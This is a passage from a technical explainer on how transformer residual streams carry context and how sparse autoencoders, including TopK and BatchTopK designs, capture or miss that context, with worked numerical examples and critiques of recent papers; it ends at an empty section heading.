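# Interpreting context-dependent computation in transformer residual streams with sparse autoencoders

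## How a token's vector takes in other tokens

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current large language model. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer of the network revises in turn. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network. Researchers train it on a language model's vectors to break each one into a small number of parts, ideally ones a person can name, such as legal language or a mention of a river. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what a trained network computes by examining its internals.

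Single neurons mostly don't work as nameable parts, because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and so spreads each feature over many neurons. SAEs are a way to undo this spreading. Researchers first got them to work on small language models in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied them to their own large models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million features, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4.

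These SAEs take one token's vector at a time as input, so how well they can show a model's use of context depends on what that vector already contains.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. Tokens do not always match words. For example, "Ralph" is typically one token with a space in front of it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without the space (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in an embedding table. This vector had 512 numbers in the original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. In large models it can have tens of thousands.

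Each layer has two parts, an attention block and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also known as a feed-forward network. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1})$$

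$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Attention takes in the vectors at every position up to $i$, while the MLP takes in only the vector at $i$, so information can move from one token to another only through attention. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

The running sum at each position is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" to the older term "embeddings", partly because the stream often "dedicates subspaces to tokens other than the present token". In the models they examined, the token embeddings occupied a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which left the rest free for later layers to write in. Whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. They also point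 out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no reason to expect the 300th number in the vector to mean anything, and the meaningful units, if there are any, are directions.

A model with no layers has only the embedding and the final matrix, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It makes the same prediction after every "bank", regardless of the surrounding text.

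Models that generate text also need a causal mask. They are trained to predict the next token, which would be trivial if a position could draw on later tokens. The mask sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero. In "the bank of the river", the vector at "river" can therefore take in information from "bank", but the vector at "bank" takes in nothing from "river" at any layer. This is easy to forget when looking at features.

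### One attention head

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel (eight per layer in the original transformer), and the block adds their outputs together. Each head has four learned matrices. With vectors written as rows, three of them produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query belongs to the position that is receiving information. Keys and values belong to the positions that might supply it. The head compares the query with each key to get an attention score, passes the scores through a softmax to get attention weights, and uses the weights to mix the values:

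$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients are very small, which slows training. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a head always attends to something, even if only to the current token, and raising one token's score reduces the weight on all the others.

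Elhage and colleagues rewrote the same calculation in a form that most later interpretability work has used. The query and key matrices only ever appear as a product, and so do the value and output matrices. Multiplying them out gives two combined matrices, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, and the head becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

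The first matrix is the QK circuit, which determines how much weight each earlier token gets. The second is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. The head copies through a narrow bottleneck (64 of 512 dimensions in the original transformer), so it carries over only a small part of the source vector.

Where a head attends is separate from what it sends, and this separation causes errors. Suppose a one-layer model uses a single head to learn the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At both "in" and "at", the head attends back to "keep", and the OV circuit sends the same information to both positions because what it sends depends only on the source token. Raising the probability of the two correct phrases therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights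 of real one-layer models, which shows that the separation exists in practice.

They also describe a technique that later methods for tracing context rely on. They run the model once and record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, the remaining computation is linear, so they can split the output exactly into contributions from each token. This does not explain the recorded weights themselves.

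### "The river bank" with numbers

This example uses the phrase "the river bank" and a single head at the position of "bank". The scores and values below are invented. Each value is how far a token's vector, after passing through the OV circuit, extends along a direction that represents water.

| Token | Score | e^score | Weight | Value along "water" | Added to "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
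| river | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.0 |
| bank | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The vector at "bank" gains 0.67 × 3, or about 2.0, along the water direction. The head adds its output to the stream, which still holds the original embedding of "bank". In "the savings bank", with the same scores but a source token whose value points toward money, the gain along the water direction would be zero, so the same token would have a different vector.

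The example leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that current models apply before each block. It also assumes that the vector at "river" holds only information about "river", which is true at the first layer but seldom afterward. If the text were "the muddy river bank", an early head could copy information from "muddy" into the vector at "river", and a later head could copy it from there to "bank". The vector at "bank" would then hold information from "muddy" even though no head at "bank" had attended to "muddy". Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head. These chains did not matter much in their two-layer models, but a model with dozens of layers can form far more of them. A large attention weight on "river" at layer 20 therefore shows which position a head read from, but not which word the information originally came from.

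### What the MLP can do with it

The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues apply the feed-forward layer to every position "separately and identically", so it cannot read directly from other tokens' vectors. But its input is $x_i^{\text{mid}}$, the stream after attention has added its output, so it can combine what attention added with what was there before.

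Say the embedding of "bank" has length 1 along a direction for the word itself, and one neuron in the MLP computes

$$\max(0,\ \text{bank} + \text{water} - 2.5)$$

For "the river bank" this gives 1 + 2.0 − 2.5 = 0.5. For "the savings bank" the sum is negative, so the output is zero. The output is also zero for any other word whose vector takes in the same amount of "water". The neuron has computed an "and", and the second matrix can write the result into the stream as a new direction that means roughly "edge of a river". Neither token supplied that direction, and it disappears if either is removed, so there is no clean way to divide the credit for it between "river" and "bank".

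### How word order gets in

The formula for the attention score does not use the positions $i$ and $j$ themselves. Li (2026) explains in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that without a mask or any position signal, shuffling the input tokens of an attention layer shuffles its outputs in the same way. A model therefore needs some way to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

The original solution was to add a position vector $p_i$ to each token's embedding $e_i$ before the first layer, so that the residual stream starts as $x_i^0 = e_i + p_i$. Vaswani and colleagues built $p_i$ from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, and got nearly identical results when they let the model learn the position vectors instead. Either way, position information is in the stream from the start, so it reaches the queries, keys and values, and anything else that reads the stream, including an SAE.

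Rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*, adds nothing to the stream. It acts inside each head, on the queries and keys. It splits each of these vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Writing $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, the dot product in the score becomes

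$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

since turning back by $i$ steps and forward by $j$ leaves a turn of $j - i$. Each vector is rotated by its absolute position, yet the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens and on their content. *RoFormer*'s scheme has since become the standard one: *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes it as the most common choice for ordinary multi-head attention.

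The pairs rotate at different speeds. In the standard setup, the fastest turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian. If a query and key line up perfectly in the fastest pair at a distance of one token, their dot product in that pair falls to 54 percent of that value at a distance of two. In the slowest pair, a hundred more tokens of distance make almost no difference. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) found that the queries and keys in Google's Gemma 7B were largest in the slow pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. The fast pairs mattered in a few heads that attend almost purely by position, such as a first-layer head that always attends to the previous token.

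Su and colleagues claimed that rotary encoding weakens the link between two tokens as they move apart, and listed this as an advantage. Barbero and colleagues dispute that this has to happen. They prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at that distance, and that with random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance. Their argument seems right to the extent that real queries and keys differ from the constant, aligned vectors that the decay claim assumes. It means that one cannot assume the information in a token's vector came from the nearest words.

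Rotary models usually leave value vectors unrotated. "Bank" therefore receives the same value vector from "river" whether the two are one token apart or fifty, and only the attention weight changes. Activations can still carry position, because the causal mask by itself treats positions differently (the first token can attend only to itself), but the rotary encoding does not add it to them directly.

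### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes one activation $x$ and tries to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the active features' directions:

$$f_k(x) = \sigma\big(e_k \cdot (x - b) + c_k\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x)\, d_k$$

Feature $k$ has an encoder direction $e_k$, a bias $c_k$ and a decoder direction $d_k$. All features share a constant offset $b$. The function $\sigma$ keeps most activations at zero. The number of features $m$ is much larger than the length of $x$, often by a factor of ten or more. Another common name for a feature is "latent". L0 is the average number of features active on a token, and the reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x}$.

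In the earlier design, $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero (a ReLU) and the training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k(x)|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off between them. The penalty is known to shrink all activations toward zero, including those of features that are present in the input, because it falls whenever an activation gets smaller. L0 also can't be set directly, so one has to try different values of $\lambda$ and measure the L0 that results.

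Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is $k$ and the main loss is only the reconstruction term. They added a small auxiliary loss to revive features that had stopped firing. In their experiments, up to 90 percent of features went dead without countermeasures, compared with only 7 percent in the 16-million-feature SAE trained with them.

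With a fixed $k$, TopK keeps as many activations for a comma as for a dense technical term. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) applied the limit to the whole batch, the group of tokens that training processes at one time. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations, regardless of which tokens they belong to. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the batch holds two tokens, one with candidate activations 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, the other with 1, 0.8 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 1 and 0.8 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and 1 for the second.

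In Bussmann and colleagues' tests of BatchTopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active features were the beginning-of-text marker, which has no earlier context. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models. On Gemma, it also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, at every setting tested. But it did less damage than JumpReLU to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people find the features easier to interpret.

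During training, BatchTopK makes the tokens in a batch compete for a shared budget of activations, so one token's activations can crowd out another's. This doesn't give the SAE a view of the other tokens, which need not come from the same text. After training, the SAE switches to a single fixed threshold estimated from training batches, so an input's features no longer depend on the rest of the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this recipe for every SAE it trains. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the statistical assumption behind BatchTopK and finds that it amounts to drawing each token's features independently of other tokens'.

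An SAE can miss a large part of what is in a model's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. We can't tell from this result whether the missing part is mostly about context or about something else.

### What the SAE gets from "bank"

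Suppose an SAE has a feature whose encoder direction is the water direction, with length 1, and whose bias is −0.5. Ignoring the shared offset, the feature's activation on "the river bank" is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the decoder direction is the same, the feature reconstructs 1.5 of the original 2.0, and the remaining 0.5 becomes reconstruction error unless another feature supplies it. On "the savings bank" the sum is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the feature's activation is 0.

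The current token was "bank" both times. The encoder received only that token's vector, but the feature's activation changed with an earlier word because attention had already put that word's effect into the vector. A per-token SAE can therefore have context-driven features. Real SAEs seem to have them too. Shu and colleagues cite a GPT-4 feature that responds to the idea that humans have flaws, for instance in a sentence about an imperfect but loving father. That idea is hard to attribute to any one word, but only a test that changes the earlier text and keeps the token fixed would show whether the feature depends on context.

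The SAE cannot determine from the vector how the 2.0 along the water direction got there. It could have come from a different head that gave "river" a weight of 0.5 and copied a value of length 4, from "river" and "ferry" contributing 1.0 each, or from an MLP. The feature's activation depends only on $e_k \cdot x$, so it is 1.5 in every case. Other features may provide some evidence, since a head that attends to the previous token can leave a trace of that token's identity in the stream. But a trace showing that "river" came just before does not identify which head wrote the water component.

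Recovering the calculation 0.67 × 3 requires the attention weight and the vector at "river", and neither is in the vector at "bank". Explaining why "river" scored 2 also requires the query and the key. Even methods designed to follow information between tokens can leave such scores unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) held attention weights fixed and followed features through the OV circuits of a small language model. The researchers write that this accounts for the information that moves between tokens "but not why the model moved that information". When the model correctly completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had hardly any influence on the answer in the resulting graph. The researchers suspect that it acted mainly by changing where the model attended, which their method left out.

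## What a per-token SAE assumes about context

Researchers usually train a per-token SAE on shuffled activations pooled from many texts, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* does for its ordinary SAEs. Shuffling does not harm training, because the loss on one token does not depend on any other token.

Yet the order of the tokens holds a lot of information, because neighboring tokens have similar activations. A long English passage rarely turns into a long Chinese passage from one token to the next, so if a feature for "long English passage" applies at one position, it almost always applies at the next. A per-token SAE can't use this regularity. If the feature applies to a hundred tokens, the SAE has to activate it a hundred times, using some of the sparsity budget each time.

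This complaint predates its mathematical form, and it may explain a familiar pattern in SAE features. Many features clearly belong to texts on one subject but switch on and off within those texts for no apparent reason. Perhaps the feature applies to the whole passage, and the SAE activates it only at tokens where it improves reconstruction enough to justify another active feature. A label such as "texts about AI agency" would then describe the texts correctly but not explain why the feature activates at some of their tokens and not others.

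### The prior inside the loss

*Priors in Time* put the complaint in terms of probability. Take a text with $T$ tokens. Write $z_t$ for the list of all feature activations at position $t$, and $D$ for the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, and leave out the shared offset. Summed over the text, the SAE loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \Big)$$

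where $R$ is the sparsity penalty. In a ReLU SAE, that is the sum of the absolute activations.

Now forget the SAE for a moment and ask which features are most probable, given the activations. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) \;\propto\; P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid z_1,\dots,z_T)\; P(z_1,\dots,z_T)$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which is high when the features account well for the activations. The second is the prior, the plausibility of a combination of features before anyone has looked at an activation. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the most probable features are the ones that minimize

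$$-\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid z_1,\dots,z_T) \;-\; \log P(z_1,\dots,z_T)$$

If every activation equals its reconstruction plus Gaussian noise of a suitable size, the first term is the sum of the squared errors $\lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2$, plus a constant. That is the first half of the SAE loss. The second half must then be the negative logarithm of the prior, which gives

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t} R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

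When a joint probability has a separate factor for each token, the tokens are independent draws. The factor has the same form at every position, so the draws all come from the same distribution. For a given decoder, minimizing the loss therefore amounts to finding the most probable features under the assumption that the tokens of a text are independent.

With $\lambda = 1$, the prior gives a weight of $e^{-2} \times e^{-2} = e^{-4}$ to a feature for English being active with strength 2 on two tokens in a row. It gives the same weight to the English feature being active on the first token and a Chinese feature on the second, both with strength 2. Any sensible prior for text would make the first case far more likely.

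The other common designs lead to the same result. TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active features instead of using a penalty like the ReLU design. *Priors in Time* uses a Lagrange multiplier to turn this limit into a penalty in the loss. In each case, the penalty is a sum over tokens.

| SAE | What training imposes | Prior for each token, at every position |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | a penalty on total strength | each feature's strength is a separate draw, with small values most likely |
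| JumpReLU | a penalty on the number of active features | the number of active features varies, with no set average |
| TopK | exactly $K$ active features per token | $K$ features are active, and every set of $K$ is equally likely |
| BatchTopK | $K$ active features per token on average | the number of active features varies, with an average of $K$ |

The BatchTopK row is slightly approximate, because tokens that share a budget are not strictly independent. In a batch of thousands of tokens, this dependence is very weak.

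Under all four priors, the expected number of active features is the same at token 5 as at token 500, even though the model has a hundred times as much context at token 500.

### How activations change along a text

If real activations matched this prior, their statistics would not depend on position, and activations at different tokens would be uncorrelated. *Priors in Time* tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The test texts came from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and code.

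They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. For a position $t$, they took the activations from $M$ different texts, scaled each one to length 1, averaged the squared dot product over all pairs of texts, and took the reciprocal:

$$\hat{d}(t) = \left( \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \big( x_t^{(a)} \cdot x_t^{(b)} \big)^2 \right)^{-1}$$

If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the average is $1/k$ and the estimate is $k$. If nearly all of them point the same way, the estimate is close to 1. In both models, the estimate rose steadily with position.

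For comparison, the researchers built a stationary surrogate, an artificial version of the data whose statistics are the same at every position. They shuffled the positions within each text, so that "position 300" held activations from throughout the texts. The surrogate's dimension stayed nearly constant, as it had to after the shuffling, so the comparison mainly confirms that the estimate does not drift by itself.

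The researchers conclude that later tokens need more features, meaning that the budget should grow along the text. That doesn't follow from this measurement, which compares different texts at the same position. It captures how varied the texts are, not how much a single activation contains. Suppose every activation contains exactly one feature. If the texts draw on 10 equally common features at position 5 and on 100 at position 500, the estimate rises from 10 to 100, yet each activation still needs only one feature. Openings of texts probably do resemble each other more than middles do. The formula also doesn't subtract the average activation, so if all texts share a component early on that fades later, the estimate would rise as it fades.

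Reconstruction that gets worse along a text would be better evidence that the budget is too tight. An earlier workshop version of *Priors in Time* reports this, along with poorer recovery of concepts.

Next, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each activation and those a few to a few dozen tokens before it. For tokens the same distance apart, the similarity was different early in a text than late in it. The surrogate for this test replaces each similarity with the average over all pairs at the same distance, which keeps the correlations between tokens and removes only their dependence on position. The comparison is therefore evidence against the assumption that all tokens come from the same distribution. It provides little evidence about independence, because activations that share a large average component have a high cosine similarity even when they are otherwise unrelated.

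The third measurement concerns independence, and for this one the researchers did subtract the average. They computed how much of the variance of the activation at position $t$ lies in the span of the earlier activations, meaning how much of it a weighted sum of them can reproduce. With 500 earlier tokens, the share was as high as 80 percent.

This figure needs a baseline, because even 500 random directions would capture some of the variance. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so for noise that is equally strong in every direction, 500 random directions would capture 500/2,304 of the variance, or about 22 percent. The conference version of *Priors in Time* plots a random-directions baseline and a first-token baseline next to the measurements, and gives a fitted curve for each of the two models. The middle column below comes from those curves, and the last column comes from the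 division above.

| Position | Variance in the span of earlier activations | Even noise in the span of as many random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–25% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 55–59% | 4% |
| 500 | 71–76% | 22% |

The gap is large, but random directions are a weak baseline. Real activations are much stronger in some directions than in others, and texts of all kinds share many of the strong ones. Five hundred activations from an unrelated document would span many of these shared directions and capture far more than 22 percent. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 80 percent comes from the context and how much comes from what all texts have in common. The weights are also fitted to the activation being reconstructed, so 80 percent is an upper limit for any method that predicts the activation by choosing the weights from the earlier tokens alone.

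None of this justifies the prior, because neighboring tokens in a text are obviously related. It is still unclear how strong the relation is and whether it harms an SAE.

### A budget below the local dimension

*Priors in Time* proposes one kind of harm, which it calls support switching. The support is the set of features active on a token. Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface that has $m$ dimensions around some point. If the SAE reconstructs them well using at most $K < m$ features at a time, then some nearby points must have different supports.

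Suppose an SAE that can activate only one feature at a time has to represent points on a small patch of a tabletop, which is two-dimensional. Each feature can reach only the points along a single ray from the SAE's offset, because only the feature's strength can vary. The SAE therefore needs many features, with rays in different directions, to get close to every point on the patch. As a point slides across the patch, a small movement from the neighborhood of one ray into the next turns one feature off and another on. If the SAE could activate two features with suitable directions, it could follow the point all the way across by smoothly adjusting their strengths.

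The proof generalizes this idea. If the same $K$ features were active everywhere around the point, the reconstructions would fill at most $K$ dimensions while the activations filled $m$, so the SAE would reconstruct some activations badly. The paper's main text also claims the result for a budget equal to $m$, but the proof covers only smaller budgets. The claim can fail when the budget equals $m$, as the tabletop with a budget of two shows.

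An SAE with too small a budget may obscure slow changes in context. The paper gives the example of a short dialogue in which one speaker goes through the days of a week. If the activations move along a smooth path as the week passes, the SAE cuts the path into pieces and gives each piece its own features. Someone who looks only at the features would see a series of unrelated things and miss the gradual change. The researchers connect this with feature splitting, the known tendency of SAEs to divide one concept among several narrower features.

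The proposition is sound for budgets below $m$, but nobody has shown that its condition holds for context in a real model. The dimension estimate from the Pile does not show this, because it measures the spread of activations across all texts, which can be large even if the surface around each activation has only a few dimensions. Every real SAE also has some reconstruction error, so it can leave out directions in which the surface is thin without switching any latents. The conference version omits the proposition.

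### Persistence in single features

All of these measurements concern whole activations, so two texts could show the same correlation between tokens for different reasons, one because of its topic and the other because of its style. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* looks at individual features. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs on Pile activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model made for research. They used two designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains a small dictionary inside a larger one so that the small one learns more general features. Each SAE had 16,384 features and a budget of 20 active features per token.

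Their first question was how long a feature's direction stays prominent in the residual stream after the feature has fired. Let $p_k(t) = d_k \cdot x_t$ be the extent of the activation at position $t$ along the direction of feature $k$, with $d_k$ scaled to length 1. The persistence of the feature at a distance of $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_k(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_k(t+\tau) \mid k \text{ active at } t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_k(t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_k(t) \mid k \text{ active at } t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_k(t)\big]}$$

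Suppose the extent along a feature's direction is 1 on an average token, 5 on tokens where the feature fires, and 2 on tokens 16 places after a firing. Then $R_k(16) = (2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$, so a quarter of the increase remains. A value of 1 would mean that all of it remained, and 0 would mean that the extent had returned to its average.

The control documents combine sentences from different Pile documents, with no two neighboring sentences from the same source. Each sentence still makes sense, but the document has no continuing subject. The researchers measured persistence at distances from 1 to 512 tokens, for features that had fired at least 256 times.

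In both models and both SAE designs, persistence fell much more slowly in natural documents than in the shuffled control. Fitting a power law $\tau^{-\beta}$ gave an exponent of about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. On the fitted curves, persistence at 64 tokens is about 26 percent of its one-token value in natural text and 2 to 3 percent in the control. In natural documents, persistence was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens.

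This result shows that SAE directions follow the continuity of a document, but not why. The model may be carrying information forward, or the text may be repetitive, and the formula does not separate the two. For example, an article about rivers mentions rivers repeatedly, so the direction of a feature that responded only to the word "river" would look persistent even though no information had moved between tokens. Shuffling the sentences does not settle the question, because it removes the repetition along with everything else that holds a document together.

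The second experiment asks whether the SAE misses something that earlier tokens could have supplied. The researchers kept the trained SAE as it was and added to each reconstruction a contribution from the features that were active $\tau$ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\text{ctx}} = \hat{x}_t + \sum_k w_k\, f_k(x_{t-\tau})\, d_k$$

Each feature has one weight $w_k$ for a given distance, and a past activation can contribute only along the feature's own direction. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 documents and measured what fraction of the squared reconstruction error this removed on 100 others. As a control, they refitted the weights using past activations from the shuffled documents but kept the activations to reconstruct the same.

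On Pythia, activations from one token back removed 0.89 percent of the error for the BatchTopK SAE and 0.61 percent for the Matryoshka SAE. Activations from 32 tokens back removed 0.22 and 0.13 percent. On Gemma, the reduction for both SAEs was about 0.40 percent at one token back and about 0.02 percent at 16. When the past activations came from unrelated text, the correction never helped and made the reconstruction very slightly worse. The gain therefore depends on the true preceding text, though this control doesn't test whether another text on the same subject would have done nearly as well.

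Between 76 and 91 percent of the weights at a distance of one token were positive, depending on the model and the SAE. For most features, then, an activation on the previous token means that the current reconstruction has too little of that feature's direction. This is what one would expect if the sparsity budget leaves out features that apply to whole passages on some tokens, even though their directions are still present in the residual stream. A feature's recent activation would then be a good clue that it should also be active on the current token. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

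The gains are tiny, though. Part of the reason must be that the correction is crude, with a single number per feature and one distance at a time. But the main reason is probably the simplest one, that attention has already put much of the earlier text into each token's vector, where a per-token SAE can find it.

### Correlated features from an independent prior

The argument from the prior has a weak step. A prior describes what one would expect before seeing any data, but a trained SAE's encoder computes features from the activations. When neighboring activations are alike, their features will tend to be alike too, just as hourly thermometer readings are similar from one hour to the next even if the person taking them never looks at the earlier ones. *Priors in Time* leaves the encoder out of its derivation of the prior because the encoder's output depends on the data. This is legitimate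 as a derivation, but the result then describes the loss and not the features that come out of training. The paper goes beyond that result when it says that SAEs fail to capture local correlations as a consequence of the prior.

Its own measurements support a weaker claim. The researchers split the activations of short stories into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, each with about half of the signal. They then measured how closely the similarities between tokens in an SAE's features matched those in each part, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the quick part. Their features therefore reflect the quickly changing information more closely, but they also capture a substantial amount of the slowly changing information.

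The same goes for the number of active features, which only TopK forces to be equal at every position. The prior behind BatchTopK has the same average at every position, but a trained BatchTopK SAE can still use 10 features early in a text and 40 later if the activations require it.

The training objective does not reward an SAE for sharing information across tokens. For example, two SAEs might reconstruct a ten-token passage from a contract equally well, with five active features per token. In the first, a "contract" feature is active on all ten tokens. The second covers the same content with ten narrower features, each active on one token. Both have the same error and L0, and therefore the same TopK loss, so training does not favor the first SAE, although most people would find it much easier to read. If the narrower features reconstruct even slightly better, training will favor them.

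Both papers respond with SAEs that use earlier tokens, but there is also a case for keeping the per-token design. MLPs and the key and value projections act on one position's vector at a time, so features of single vectors match what the model's parts can use directly. The usual reply is that a vector may be ambiguous on its own, since later attention layers can bring in the information that settles its meaning. Both points seem right, but they apply to different questions. A per-token SAE is a reasonable tool for finding out what information a layer has available at one token. Using one to find out what stays the same over a paragraph means piecing the answer together from features that were not trained to stay the same.

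## Choosing where to read and which activations to keep

Before training an SAE, researchers choose which of the model's vectors it will read and which tokens those vectors will come from. Both choices limit what the SAE can learn about context, because no training objective can recover information that the data lacks. For example, Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens in all their experiments, including the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, so nothing in that SAE's training data depended on text more than 63 tokens back.

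### Three places in a layer

An SAE can read the residual stream after a layer, the output of the layer's attention block, or the output of its MLP. In the "river bank" example, the residual stream at "bank" contains the word itself, the 2.0 along the water direction that a head copied from "river", and the 0.5 that the MLP wrote along the "edge of a river" direction. The attention output contains only the water component, and the MLP output contains only the "edge of a river" component.

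| Site | What it can show about context | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | whether information from earlier text is available at this layer | which layer brought it in |
| Attention output | what this layer's heads have just copied | what earlier layers had already brought in |
| MLP output | what this layer computed from the word and its context together | how much of the result came from other tokens |

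The attention output comes closest to isolating context, but the separation is incomplete. A head can attend to the current token, in which case its output describes that token. A head can also copy information that the source token had received from other tokens.

The residual stream is the broadest choice, and it requires choosing a layer. Gao and colleagues read GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through, where they expected many features but not yet much specialization for predicting the next token. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers of a model, mostly using Pythia models. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, although they had expected it to stay on once it switched on, because activations at neighboring layers are similar. The active layer also differed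 between tokens, so someone who reads only layer 12 might see a feature disappear between two tokens when it has moved to another layer.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs at all three sites on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the middle layer of the 9B model, reconstruction error rose steeply over the first few tokens at every site. After that the sites differed:

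- For attention outputs, the error kept rising but was nearly flat after 100 tokens.
- For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly.
- For the residual stream, it kept rising and leveled off more gradually.

The researchers suspect that attention is most useful once there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do much local work, such as recognizing short phrases. The curves fit this explanation, but they show raw errors. If activations vary more at later positions, the error would rise there even with an equally good SAE.

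Scores from different sites are also hard to compare. Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs damaged the model's predictions more than the other two kinds, although all three missed about the same share of variance. They attribute this to one block's output being a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it hardly affects later layers. An attention-output SAE can therefore do little damage to predictions while missing much of what the heads copied.

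### SAEs on attention outputs

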